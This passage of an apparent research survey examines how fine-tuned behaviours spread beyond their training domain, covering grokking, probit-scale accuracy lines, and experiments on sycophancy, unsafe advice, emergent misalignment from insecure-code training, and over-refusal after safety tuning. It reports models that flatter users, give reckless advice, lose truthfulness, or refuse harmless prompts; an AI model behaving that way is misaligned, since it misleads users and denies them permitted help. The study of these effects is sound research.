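| 0 | 8 | 8 | −8 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 50% |
| 6 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 98.2% |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 99.97% |

The held-out margin rises by 4 at every step, but most of the rise in probability comes in the middle. If the network always picks the top-scoring answer, the entry goes from wrong to right when the margin passes zero. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, point out that smoothly growing margins can produce a sharp rise in accuracy if the margins of many held-out entries cross zero at about the same time.

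So the score can explain much of the suddenness, but not the delay. In the table, the held-out margin changes by 16 while the trained margin stays the same, which requires at least two quantities that can change separately. A network with a single trainable weight could also show a late jump, but only if its trained margin kept growing too. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the excluded loss rose while the training loss stayed flat, so the network was changing how it produced the same answers. This is evidence against the single-weight explanation for that network.

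Strength and breadth are therefore separable in the second sense here, because the right measurements can show breadth developing while accuracy on trained entries stays at its ceiling. They are only partly separable in the fourth sense. Early in training, memorized answers support accuracy only on trained entries. Later, the same five frequencies produce the answers to both trained and held-out entries, so no separate part of the network is responsible for breadth.

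### Circuit efficiency

Why would training replace a solution that already fits? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose that the general solution produces larger logits for the same size of weights. They call a mechanism inside the network a circuit, and a circuit is more efficient if it needs a smaller weight norm, ‖*θ*‖, to produce a given logit. With weight decay, the network minimizes

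loss on the examples + (*λ*/2)·‖*θ*‖²

where *λ* is now the strength of the weight decay. The first term always favours larger margins and the second favours smaller weights. When two circuits both fit the data, the network can reduce the total by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

Memorizing becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, because each new entry needs its own storage. Suppose the general circuit needs squared weights totalling 100 to give every answer a margin of 10, while memorizing needs 0.05 per entry for the same margin. Memorizing then needs a total of 50 for 1,000 entries, which is less than the general circuit needs, but 200 for 4,000 entries. The two totals are equal at 2,000 entries, which Varma and colleagues would call the critical dataset size.

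On this account, when a network must produce strong responses with limited weights, training can favour the broader solution. Grokking also requires the network to learn the general circuit more slowly than the narrow one. In a simulation with two adjustable circuits, having both learned at the same speed removed the delay, and making the general circuit less efficient prevented generalization.

Varma and colleagues tested several predictions with one-layer transformers. To isolate memorization, they trained some networks on random labels. As the dataset grew, these networks needed a larger weight norm to produce the same logits, while networks that used the general algorithm did not. Efficiency also varied a lot between runs with different starting weights.

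The theory also predicts that grokking should be reversible. Varma and colleagues trained a network on the full addition table, then continued training on only a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the rest of the table fell from near perfect to near zero, which they call ungrokking. This threshold was almost the same for every strength of weight decay they tried, as the theory predicts, because weight decay affects both circuits.

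Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might settle on a mixture. The researchers trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 entries. At least six ended with clear partial generalization, called semi-grokking, and one of these reached 83% held-out accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes before generalizing fully. Because the theory allows semi-grokking but does not strictly imply it, ungrokking is a better test of the theory.

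Ungrokking also supports separability in the third sense. Removing training examples reduces breadth, but the network can still answer the remaining ones from memory, perhaps with different margins.

The main difficulty for this theory is that grokking can happen without weight decay, as it did in Power and colleagues' run on division. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent has other effects that favour efficient circuits, such as its tendency to increase normalized margins. That would explain why grokking usually takes longer without weight decay. But Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without some form of regularization.

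An efficient solution may also fail to generalize broadly. In the example with cows and camels, the most efficient way to separate the training pictures was by their backgrounds, which failed on ordinary cows on sand. Modular addition may be unusual in that its most efficient solution is also general.

### From fixed features to learned ones

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues explain the delay as the time a network takes to leave the lazy regime and change its initial features. To show that grokking doesn't require weight decay, they trained a two-layer network without it on addition modulo 23, using plain gradient descent. The network grokked while its weight norm increased, which is hard to explain if the general circuit needs smaller weights.

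They mainly varied the output scale *α*; a larger *α* makes training lazier. Raising *α* lengthened the delay before generalization, and lowering it shortened or removed the delay. The same happened with handwritten digits and in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied, where the delay vanished at *α* = 0.15.

The delay also depends on the network's initial features. Kumar and colleagues gave random inputs labels that matched a single component of the network's initial kernel. When the labels matched the component that the kernel learns fastest, training and test loss fell together. With the 70th fastest, test loss fell much later than training loss, and with the 100th, the network did not generalize. The delay therefore occurred when the initial features were poor enough to need changing but the data were still sufficient to improve them.

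Singh and colleagues found that the effect of *α* depends on the optimizer and learning rate. They also question whether grokking transformers pass from one regime to another. In their experiments, the features changed continuously throughout training.

The delay before generalization depended on where the transformer used layer normalization, which rescales activations to a standard size. Applying it just before the feed-forward layer gave the fastest generalization of the four main designs compared. When it was applied only to the inputs that determine attention scores, the network did not generalize within 10,000 passes. Without normalization, the network relied heavily on the size of its activations while memorizing, which seems to have acted as a shortcut.

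All four main designs eventually learned similar circular representations of the numbers. How quickly a design fitted the training data did not predict how quickly it generalized, so at some points in training, two designs could perform similarly on the training data but very differently on held-out data. Architecture can therefore change breadth at a given strength in this setting, though the difference was temporary.

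### Late margin growth

The same explanation can include both a change of regime and a growing margin. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) study networks trained with weak weight decay *λ* from starting weights scaled up by a large number *α*. They prove that such a network classifies inputs for a long time like a maximum-margin classifier that uses the network's initial features and keeps them fixed. It then begins to maximize the margin of the whole network, including its features.

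The change happens around the time

*t* = (ln *α*)/*λ*

where *t* is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Until then, weight decay shrinks the starting weights roughly as *α*e^(−*λt*), and at this time they have returned to an ordinary size. With *α* = 100 and *λ* = 0.0001, *t* is about 46,000. Halving the weight decay doubles it, and so does raising *α* to 10,000. In proportion to the total time, the change becomes sharper as *α* increases.

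The same researchers trained a two-layer network on 40% of the addition table modulo 97. After a million steps, training accuracy was 100%, but held-out accuracy was still close to chance. After about ten million steps, held-out accuracy jumped to 100%. Larger starting weights or weaker weight decay delayed the jump. With no weight decay, the network still generalized eventually, but gradually.

Margin growth can lead to the general algorithm because that algorithm uses the weights efficiently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that later work proved the circular solution to modular addition maximizes the margin. It also notes that other training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task.

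Lyu and colleagues also constructed the opposite case, which they call misgrokking. A simple network reached perfect training and test accuracy, then suddenly lost much of its test accuracy as training continued. Late training moved the network toward a solution that depended on few of the inputs. This helped when the true rule used only three inputs, but hurt when the early solution, which spread its weight over many inputs, was correct. Further strengthening can therefore broaden or narrow a behaviour, depending on whether the late solution suits the task better than the early one.

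### Which solution wins, and when

A theory of grokking has to explain why a general solution eventually replaces a memorizing one and how long that takes. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) separates these two problems. It treats the two solutions as basins, which are regions of parameter values where the training loss is close to its minimum.

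The local learning coefficient measures how quickly a basin's volume shrinks as the permitted loss gets closer to the minimum. If the permitted excess loss falls tenfold, a basin with a coefficient of 2 keeps about a hundredth of its volume, while one with a coefficient of 5 keeps about a hundred-thousandth. In Bayesian theory, the basin with the smaller coefficient is more probable when the two fit the data about equally well and there is enough data.

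Cullen and colleagues derive these coefficients for a simple network and find that estimates made from training data alone track the onset of generalization. But a preference for one basin does not determine when gradient descent will reach it, and they study that timing only through experiments, so their theory explains the outcome better than the delay.

Pracher and colleagues concentrate on the delay. With a squared-error loss, weight decay prevents a network from fitting its targets exactly. If the features stay fixed, the fraction of each component of the target that remains unlearned is

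*Lλ*/(*r* + *Lλ*)

where *L* is the number of layers in a simple network without bias terms and *r* is the rate at which the kernel learns that component. For two layers and *λ* = 0.01, the error is about 2% at *r* = 1 but 50% at *r* = 0.02. A network can still classify every training example correctly with errors of this kind. According to the theory, these remaining errors then strengthen the features that the task needs, until the held-out margins become positive.

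The theory predicts a delay proportional to 1/(learning rate × weight decay), so doubling either should halve the delay. This held approximately across a grid of 84 by 90 settings for a simple network and 42 by 45 for a transformer, as long as the weight decay was weak. Stronger decay stopped the features from growing, and very strong decay prevented the network from fitting the training data.

This success does not show that grokking requires features to change. Pracher and colleagues point out that linear models with fixed features can also grok, and that recent work derived the same formula for the delay in such models. When a model with a fixed kernel learns some components much faster than others, it can fit the training set first and correct its behaviour on other inputs later. The measured changes in features are therefore better evidence of feature learning than the delay is.

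### Held-out entries are not a new kind of case

A held-out sum from an addition table uses the same operation and the same numbers as the training sums. Grokking is a late rise in strength if the covered cases are all sums modulo 113, because accuracy on held-out sums is then part of strength. It is a rise in breadth if the covered cases are only the sums used in training. Either way, grokking does not show that the network would apply what it learned to another subject or task.

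Grokking also seems less dramatic outside such tables. *Omnigrok* (2022) produced it with handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was relatively weak and required a slightly non-standard setup. Varma and colleagues expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies, rather than two clearly separate groups, so performance would not necessarily jump.

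In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested generalization to a less familiar kind of case. They trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on invented facts about 2,000 entities. The networks had to combine pairs of facts, the way a person can infer that Barack's wife was born in 1964 from knowing that his wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964.

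The training data contained every individual fact, but the researchers left 5% of the facts out of the training combinations. They tested the networks on new combinations of the other 95% (in-distribution) and on combinations of the 5% (out-of-distribution). Training accuracy passed 99% after about 14,000 steps, when in-distribution accuracy had reached at most 9.2%. In-distribution accuracy approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps. Out-of-distribution accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

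Wang and colleagues explain this by where the network stores its facts. The lower layers look up the first fact and find Michelle, and the upper layers look up the second and find 1964. The upper layers cannot read facts stored in the lower ones, so they need their own copy of any fact used in the second step. Training creates that copy only for facts that were the second step in some combination. The network therefore has a general procedure for combining facts, but cannot apply it when the second fact is missing from its upper layers.

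This explanation also fits circuit efficiency. If there are *N* single facts and *φ* times as many trained combinations, memorizing them all means storing *N*(1 + *φ*) facts, or 8.2*N* at *φ* = 7.2, while the general circuit needs at most 2*N*. Increasing *φ* made the networks generalize sooner, and at *φ* = 18 in-distribution accuracy reached 96.7% before training accuracy had levelled off. Adding entities at a constant *φ* had little effect. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence against a critical dataset size, but in modular arithmetic the set of numbers is fixed, so adding training examples also gives each number more combinations.

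On a second task, which was to compare an attribute of two entities, such as their ages, the transformers also generalized out-of-distribution after grokking. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference in generalization between the tasks to how the circuit was arranged. A sharp late rise in held-out accuracy therefore did not show how broadly the learned procedure would generalize, which depended on how the network stored the facts the procedure needed.

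Wang and colleagues suggest that sharing memory between layers could help networks combine facts. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) used transformers that share parameters, and found that grokked ones may not transfer to new facts as expected. It also reports that networks follow the same reasoning path on in-distribution data before and after grokking, whereas Wang and colleagues inferred that their networks mostly recalled whole combinations at first. The difference in architecture may explain the disagreement. There appears to be no comparable test in large pretrained language models, which learn from far more varied data and may already have procedures for combining facts before fine-tuning.

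## In-domain and out-of-domain rates compared across many training runs

Most grokking experiments follow one network at a time. To test whether strength and breadth vary together, an experimenter can instead train many models on the same task and vary the dose of training by changing the number of examples, the number of passes over the data or the learning rate. The experimenter then measures each model's in-domain and out-of-domain rates and plots the model as one point, with the in-domain rate on the horizontal axis and the out-of-domain rate on the vertical.

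If all the points fall on one curve, changing the dose only moves a model along it, and the in-domain rate is enough to predict the out-of-domain rate. If a second training method produces a different curve, the gap between the curves at a given in-domain rate is a difference in breadth that the measured strength does not explain. A matched-strength comparison measures this gap.

### Why percentages mislead near 0 and 100

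Rises from 50% to 52% and from 97.7% to 99.7% are both two percentage points, but the second removes almost nine-tenths of the remaining failures. Researchers therefore often convert rates to probits. The probit of a rate *p* is Φ⁻¹(*p*), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. A rate of 50% has a probit of 0, 84.1% has a probit of 1 and 97.7% has a probit of 2. Logits stretch the ends of the scale in much the same way.

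The table shows two imaginary training methods whose results form straight lines when plotted in probits. The out-of-domain probit is 1 less than half the in-domain probit with method A, and 1 less than a quarter of it with method B.

| In-domain rate | In-domain probit | Out-of-domain rate, A | Out-of-domain rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.9% | −1 | 6.7% | 10.6% |
| 50% | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 84.1% | 1 | 30.9% | 22.7% |
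| 97.7% | 2 | 50% | 30.9% |
| 99.87% | 3 | 69.1% | 40.1% |

As in the toy network with one weight, the relation between the in-domain and out-of-domain rates is constant in probits but not in percentages. In the last step of method A, the in-domain rate rises by 2 percentage points and the out-of-domain rate by 19, but the relative breadth in probits, which is the slope of the line, is 0.5 throughout.

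Comparing models of unequal strength can also mislead. Methods A and B look equally broad when A's in-domain rate is 84.1% and B's is 97.7%, because their out-of-domain rates are then the same. When both have an in-domain rate of 97.7%, B spreads the behaviour much less than A. When both are at 15.9%, B spreads it slightly more, because the two lines cross at 50%. A lower slope therefore means less spillover only at in-domain rates above the crossing point.

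### Image classifiers on a line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (*Accuracy on the Line*, 2021) compared in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy, on a probit scale, for more than 3,000 models, most of them image classifiers. They trained some on CIFAR-10 and tested them on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, a newer set of photographs in the same ten categories. Accuracy was lower on the newer photographs, but a straight line relating the two probit-scaled accuracies explained 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models (*R*² = 0.997). When the out-of-domain test used satellite images from later years than the training images, a straight line explained 98.4%.

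Changing the model's size, regularization, optimizer or number of passes over the data moved models along the line relating in-domain to out-of-domain accuracy, but did not change the line itself. Training on as little as 1% of CIFAR-10 had the same effect. Nearest-neighbour methods and kernel machines, which do not learn features, followed the same line as deep networks. In these tests, learning features seems to have raised both accuracies together.

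Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why this happens. Suppose two classes of images form round clouds of points, centred at *μ* and −*μ*, with spread *σ*. The accuracy of a linear classifier with weights *w* then has the probit

(*w*·*μ*) / (*σ*‖*w*‖)

which is the distance from the centre of a cloud to the decision boundary, in units of the spread. Now suppose that in the new images the centres are *a* times as far from the origin and the spread is *g* times as large. The centres may also shift in a random direction, but in a space with many dimensions this hardly affects a classifier that does not depend on the direction. The new probit is therefore about *a*/*g* times the old one. With *a* = 0.7 and *g* = 1, an accuracy of 97.7% becomes 91.9%.

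Training changes both accuracies by changing *w*, but the slope *a*/*g* depends only on the images. If real classifiers worked this way, ordinary training choices could not separate strength from breadth in the third sense.

The model also predicts that the linear relationship will fail if the new images vary in different directions from the old ones. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 photographs. *R*² was 0.44 with noise of equal size in every direction and 0.93 with noise that varied in the same directions as the photographs.

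This supports the explanation, but a good fit in probits does not by itself establish it. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) reports that, for one set of accuracies, two joined straight segments fitted the untransformed values almost exactly as well as a single line fitted the probits.

Many of these tests may also measure strength twice rather than strength and breadth, because the new photographs show familiar kinds of object, as in the studies of margins.

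Pretrained models did not always fall on the line. Models pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and then fine-tuned fell on the usual line for CIFAR-10 and satellite images but on a different one for wildlife photographs from new cameras. Miller and colleagues also found a line relating accuracy on CIFAR-10 to accuracy on STL, with an *R*² of 0.995. But Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues compared two ways of fine-tuning that were almost equally accurate on CIFAR-10 but not on STL, so the two could hardly both lie on that line.

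### Equal strength without equal breadth

Chance alone can change breadth. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. On unseen examples from MNLI, the dataset used for training, every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

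They then tested the models on sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. For instance, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although both sentences use the same words. Accuracy on such swaps ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A model that treats shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from another can do well on MNLI, so the in-domain score is a poor measure of how much the model depends on this shortcut.

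An in-domain score of 84% is well below the ceiling, so any large differences in strength between the models would probably have shown in the score. Breadth varied at matched strength, but a developer could not choose it in advance and could only train many copies and test each one. The models were also fairly consistent on five of the six main categories of test sentence.

Miller and colleagues found a similar scatter in Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images for detecting breast cancer. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals, accuracy on images from another hospital ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%.

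Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that some of this scatter hides a trade-off. They took ten networks pretrained on the Camelyon17 task from different random starts and retrained the final layer of each for one to ten passes over the data. For nearly every network, the retrained models with higher in-domain accuracy tended to have lower out-of-domain accuracy. But when they plotted all ten networks together, using only the models trained for ten passes, the points formed a vertical line and the trade-off was no longer visible.

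How an experimenter chooses and groups the runs can therefore determine the answer. Teney and colleagues also used a method that trains classifiers to depend on different features, which made the trade-off much easier to see. They found inverse relations, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets. In one of these, Waterbirds, the background can act as a shortcut, as in the example with cows and camels.

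Such shortcuts can also make the relation between in-domain and out-of-domain rates nonlinear. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) compares accuracy between subgroups of a dataset and finds that the relation stays curved after a probit transform when the data contain a misleading correlation, but becomes straight when they do not.

Wrong labels can reverse the slope of the relation between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned more than 400 image classifiers on satellite photographs in which the region was misleadingly associated with the label. With correct labels, the two accuracies rose together. When the researchers corrupted labels with probability 0.5, the relation became negative among models that fitted every training label. It stayed positive but was weaker among models that did not fit every label because of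 early stopping, stronger regularization or narrower layers.

For example, suppose the relevant feature gives a photograph a score of 1, and any positive score is correct. To memorize wrong labels, the classifier has also put weights of size 0.02 on 100 irrelevant features, each equal to 1 or −1 at random. On familiar photographs these features mostly cancel out, so together they typically change the score by only about 0.2. If the new photographs shift every irrelevant feature by 1 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 2, to about −1, and the answer becomes wrong.

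In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations with a linear classifier, adding more training data, some of it mislabelled, kept improving in-domain accuracy while reducing out-of-domain accuracy. More training data can therefore make a learned behaviour both stronger and narrower if the model learns some noise.

### Unsafe advice and sycophancy

The classifiers in these studies choose among a few labels. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) applied the same design to language models that write free text. It studied two "personas", or consistent patterns of behaviour: sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and giving unsafe advice.

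The experiments used five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama-3, OLMo-3, two versions of Qwen2.5, and Falcon Mamba, which has a different architecture from the others. Models fine-tuned to give unsafe advice were trained on questions about either medicine or extreme sports, then tested on the other subject and on cooking, cybersecurity, home repairs and social advice. Models fine-tuned for sycophancy were trained on legal or medical questions, then tested on both of those subjects and on finance, security and sport. Another language model judged each answer.

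The main dose was the learning rate, which ranged from 0.00000001 to 0.01. The number of examples, number of passes, batch size (how many examples each step uses) and weight decay also varied, but only in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Rates of 0% and 100% have infinite probits, so the rate for *k* unsafe answers out of *n* was calculated as (*k* + 0.5)/(*n* + 1). With 256 questions, a score of 100% becomes a probit of about 2.9, which is the highest strength this method can measure.

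When training could change every layer, the results of all five models fell close to a single line for each pair of subjects. After training on medical questions, a linear fit explained 97% of the variation in unsafe advice about home repairs. *R*² rounded to 0.9 or higher for all ten subject pairs for unsafe advice and all four for sycophancy after legal training.

Changing most training settings mainly moved models along these lines. In the larger Qwen model, the slope differed by at most 0.13 between full fine-tuning and LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. Malladi and colleagues' theory would suggest such a similarity if fine-tuning is lazy.

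Changing the weight decay also altered the slope by at most 0.13, but this was a weak test. One pass over 2,048 examples in batches of 16 takes 128 steps, and at a learning rate of 0.0001, the strongest decay tested would shrink the weights by only about 0.1% over the whole run. The test of training duration was also limited, covering only one, two and three passes.

The lines also predict less accurately for a model they were not fitted to. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted each line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. They scored these predictions with a version of *R*² that is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the fifth model's average, and negative for worse ones. The median score was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice, where 7 of the 50 scores were negative. A typical error was about 10 percentage points.

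OLMo-3 was the clearest outlier. When the researchers trained it on extreme sports and tested it on medical questions, its slope was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four models. A developer who relied on the shared line could therefore badly misjudge how far a behaviour would spread in a new model.

### Training only some of the layers

Mukherjee and colleagues found a larger change in slope when they trained only three consecutive layers and froze the rest. For transfer from medical questions to home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. The slope was lower for the last three layers in all ten pairs of subjects and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model.

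| Model, training subject and test subject | First three layers | All layers | Last three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3, medicine to extreme sports | 1.15 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion), medicine to cybersecurity | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Lines with different slopes can cross, so the slopes alone do not show which models gave less unsafe advice. The researchers therefore paired runs that trained the first layers with runs that trained the last layers, matching runs whose in-domain rates were within two percentage points of each other. The runs in a pair otherwise had the same training settings, except that the learning rate could differ.

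Training the last layers gave a lower out-of-domain rate in 63.2% of 1,450 comparisons, with a median difference of about 2 points. Many of these runs had hardly learned the behaviour, so there was little to spread. In the 376 comparisons where both in-domain rates were at least 50%, training the last layers gave a lower out-of-domain rate 94.4% of the time, and the median difference was 28 points.

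Near the ceiling, runs with similar in-domain percentages can still differ in strength. In-domain rates of 97.7% and 99.7% are only two points apart, but their probits differ by 0.75. On a line with a slope of 0.63, that could change the out-of-domain rate by up to about 19 points. Even if this mismatch consistently favoured the last layers, it would be too small to explain the full median difference. A more serious limitation is that about three-quarters of the 1,450 comparisons came from one model, and many of them shared the same pair of runs.

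The choice of judge changes the rates much more than it changes this pattern. On a shared set of answers, the original judge classified 25.4% as unsafe, while GPT-4o, using the criteria from Betley and colleagues' work on emergent misalignment, classified 4.3% as misaligned. With either judge, the slope from medical questions to home repairs was steeper for the first layers than for the last ones.

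These experiments support separability in the third sense for unsafe advice, since the choice of which layers to train changes breadth at a given strength. Most of the other settings do not allow this control. The evidence for separability in the fourth sense is weaker. If only the early layers were responsible for breadth, training only the last layers should not affect other subjects, but it gave a slope of 0.37, well above zero.

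The cause of the depth effect has not been established either. Mukherjee and colleagues tried activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations as it answers, without changing its weights. In the larger Qwen model, steering produced the most unsafe advice at middle layers, and the slope under steering showed no consistent trend with depth. So how easily unsafe behaviour can be triggered at each layer does not explain why training early layers spreads it more.

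Training later layers may also reduce useful breadth. When the researchers fine-tuned the same model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, training later layers again gave lower slopes, this time for its accuracy on other kinds of passage and in other languages.

Sycophancy did not follow the depth pattern. Its out-of-domain rate was about equal to its in-domain rate whichever layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained. They suggest that sycophancy generalizes more easily, so that other subjects are effectively in-domain.

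The wording of the prompts may be a simpler explanation. In the examples of both legal and medical training data, a user gives a name and then states a mistaken belief. If the test questions on finance or sport have the same form, they change the subject but keep the form in which the model learned to agree with users. A test that embeds mistaken beliefs in essays or computer code could show whether the sycophancy is broad.

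### Doses of safety training

Developers face the same problem when they train a model to refuse harmful requests. They want it to refuse new harmful requests, but the training can spill over and make it refuse harmless ones that look similar, which is called over-refusal.

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples, most of which showed a refusal. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially.

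After training on 2,000 examples, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave overcautious replies to more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" Standard tests of general ability showed no loss, so an evaluator who used only those tests and harmful prompts would have found the model safer and missed the overcaution.

Over-refusal can keep growing after harmful answers have become rare, even without a separate cause. In the imaginary method A, the out-of-domain rate also keeps rising after the in-domain rate nears its ceiling.

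Refusal was narrower across different wordings of the same request. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") and others on the same requests worded as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). The models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often than those trained on instructions. Safety training can therefore spread too far across harmless requests with dangerous-sounding words and not far enough across different wordings of a harmful request, which a single measure of breadth would miss.

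*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that existing remedies explain little about why models refuse harmless requests when their safety labels are correct. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), Lu, Xu and colleagues propose an answer based on the gradient kernel. They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 refusals of harmful requests. As safety training continued, refusals of harmful and harmless-but-suspicious prompts rose together. The kernel between the two kinds of prompt was large and stayed fairly stable, which is what lazy training would produce.

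This measurement used only 25 prompts of each kind and only the first token of the answer. It recorded the size of the kernel but not its sign, so it shows how strongly training on one prompt affects another, but not in which direction.

Lu and colleagues then tried to change the kernel before safety training. In an extra stage, they trained each model to produce different middle-layer activations for harmful prompts than for suspicious-looking ones. They compared this with ordinary safety training and with safety training that included suspicious-looking prompts with helpful answers. The table gives the share of answers to harmful prompts that a judge model considered safe, and the share of harmless prompts refused on OR-Bench, a test set not used in training.

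| Model | Training | Safe answers to harmful prompts | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ordinary | 72% | 28% |
| | With harmless examples | 77% | 31% |
| | With the extra stage | 81% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 95% | 66% |
| | With harmless examples | 95% | 47% |
| | With the extra stage | 94% | 29% |
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary | 93% | 41% |
| | With harmless examples | 91% | 41% |
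| | With the extra stage | 91% | 15% |

For the two larger models, this is close to a matched-strength comparison, because safety changed by at most two points while refusals of harmless prompts fell by more than half. The kernel between the two kinds of prompt also fell substantially after the extra stage, as it should if the explanation is right. However, the two larger models' answers then won only about 46% of comparisons with those of the ordinary safety-trained models, and scores on some knowledge tests fell.

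The content of the examples can matter more than their number. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes over-refusal to harmless cues that the model learns to associate with refusal because they appear in harmful training requests. The researchers extracted these cues and used them to write 248 harmless examples. Models trained with these examples refused far fewer harmless requests than models trained with about 22,000 general instructions, and in one of the main comparisons they were also safer.

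*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares safety examples that contain a refusal statement, an explanation of why the request is a problem, or both. Models trained only on the explanations refused fewer harmless requests at every dose from 256 to 2,048 examples. But the explanations may have made refusal weaker without making it narrower, since equal numbers of examples do not guarantee equally strong refusal. Ruling this out would require showing that the models handle harmful requests equally well.

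## What rises first during a single training run

The models in those comparisons had mostly finished training, so they show where runs end up but not whether strength or breadth develops first. An experimenter can check the order by saving copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and testing each one on the trained task and on unrelated questions. If the model learns its task long before the behaviour spreads, a developer could stop training in between.

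### Insecure code, checkpoint by checkpoint

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code and, separately, on secure code as a control. They repeated both runs with a different random seed for nearly every model. They saved checkpoints about every five steps and scored the models' completions of the 240 sentence openings from 0 to 10 for alignment. They counted a run as misaligned if the insecure-code version scored significantly lower than the secure-code one.

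Only 2 of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned with both seeds. Three more did with one seed, which makes 7 misaligned runs out of 23. For each of these runs, the table gives the share of the task the model had learned by its last checkpoint without significant misalignment. Training lasted about 40 steps.

| Model | Task learned, seed 100 | Task learned, seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
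| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 93.3% by step 8 | 100% by step 8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.6% by step 24 | 75.1% by step 12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No significant misalignment | 87.2% by step 28 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | No significant misalignment | 100% by step 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | No significant misalignment | 98.5% by step 36 |

The model had learned an average of 93% of the task across the seven runs, and at least 90% in five of them. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that misalignment comes from continuing to train after the model has nearly mastered the task.

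Each percentage is the fall in a code-security score so far divided by the total fall over the run. A figure of 100% therefore means that the model writes code as insecure as the final model's, not necessarily that its code is always insecure.

### Two patterns, sometimes in one run

Schreiber and Goldstein describe two ways a run can go. In "Solve-Then-Generalize" learning, the model masters the narrow task first, and further training then changes its other behaviour too. In "Generalize-First" learning, the narrow skill and the broader behaviour develop together from the start, as if the model had learned something general, such as being deceptive, and writing insecure code was one case of it. They regard these as the ends of a spectrum.

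The examples of Generalize-First learning come from TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common human falsehoods. Insecure-code training significantly reduced truthfulness in 13 runs. In 11 of these, the models had learned an average of 99% of the task by their last safe checkpoint. In the other two, truthfulness fell almost immediately. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base with seed 200 was last safe at step 3, with 5.9% of the task learned, and Llama-3.1-70B with seed 100 was last safe at step 12, with none of it learned.

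These patterns do not seem to be specific to particular models, because with the other seed the same two models stayed truthful until they had learned 100% and 93.2% of the task. A single run can also show both patterns. The DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run that lost truthfulness after step 3 showed no significant misalignment in its completions of the sentence openings until after step 36 (see the table above). Whether strength or breadth seems to come first therefore depends on which new cases the evaluator tests.

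### Medical advice gives the opposite order

Schreiber and Goldstein also fine-tuned the 12 models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned on the sentence openings. One model had no safe checkpoint. The other 11 were last safe at step 4 or earlier, when they had made 38.6% of their progress on average. None had made more than 72.4%, so stopping early could not have kept 90% of the progress and avoided misalignment in any of the models.

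The most likely reason is that many of the sentence openings concern harm and safety, as bad medical advice does. If so, they are partly covered cases, and the early rise is partly a rise in strength. TruthfulQA is further from the training data, and truthfulness on it declined later. Seven models became less truthful, and stopping training after at least 90% of their progress would have prevented this in four of them. Schreiber and Goldstein report a success rate of four out of six because they leave out a model that had no safe checkpoint.

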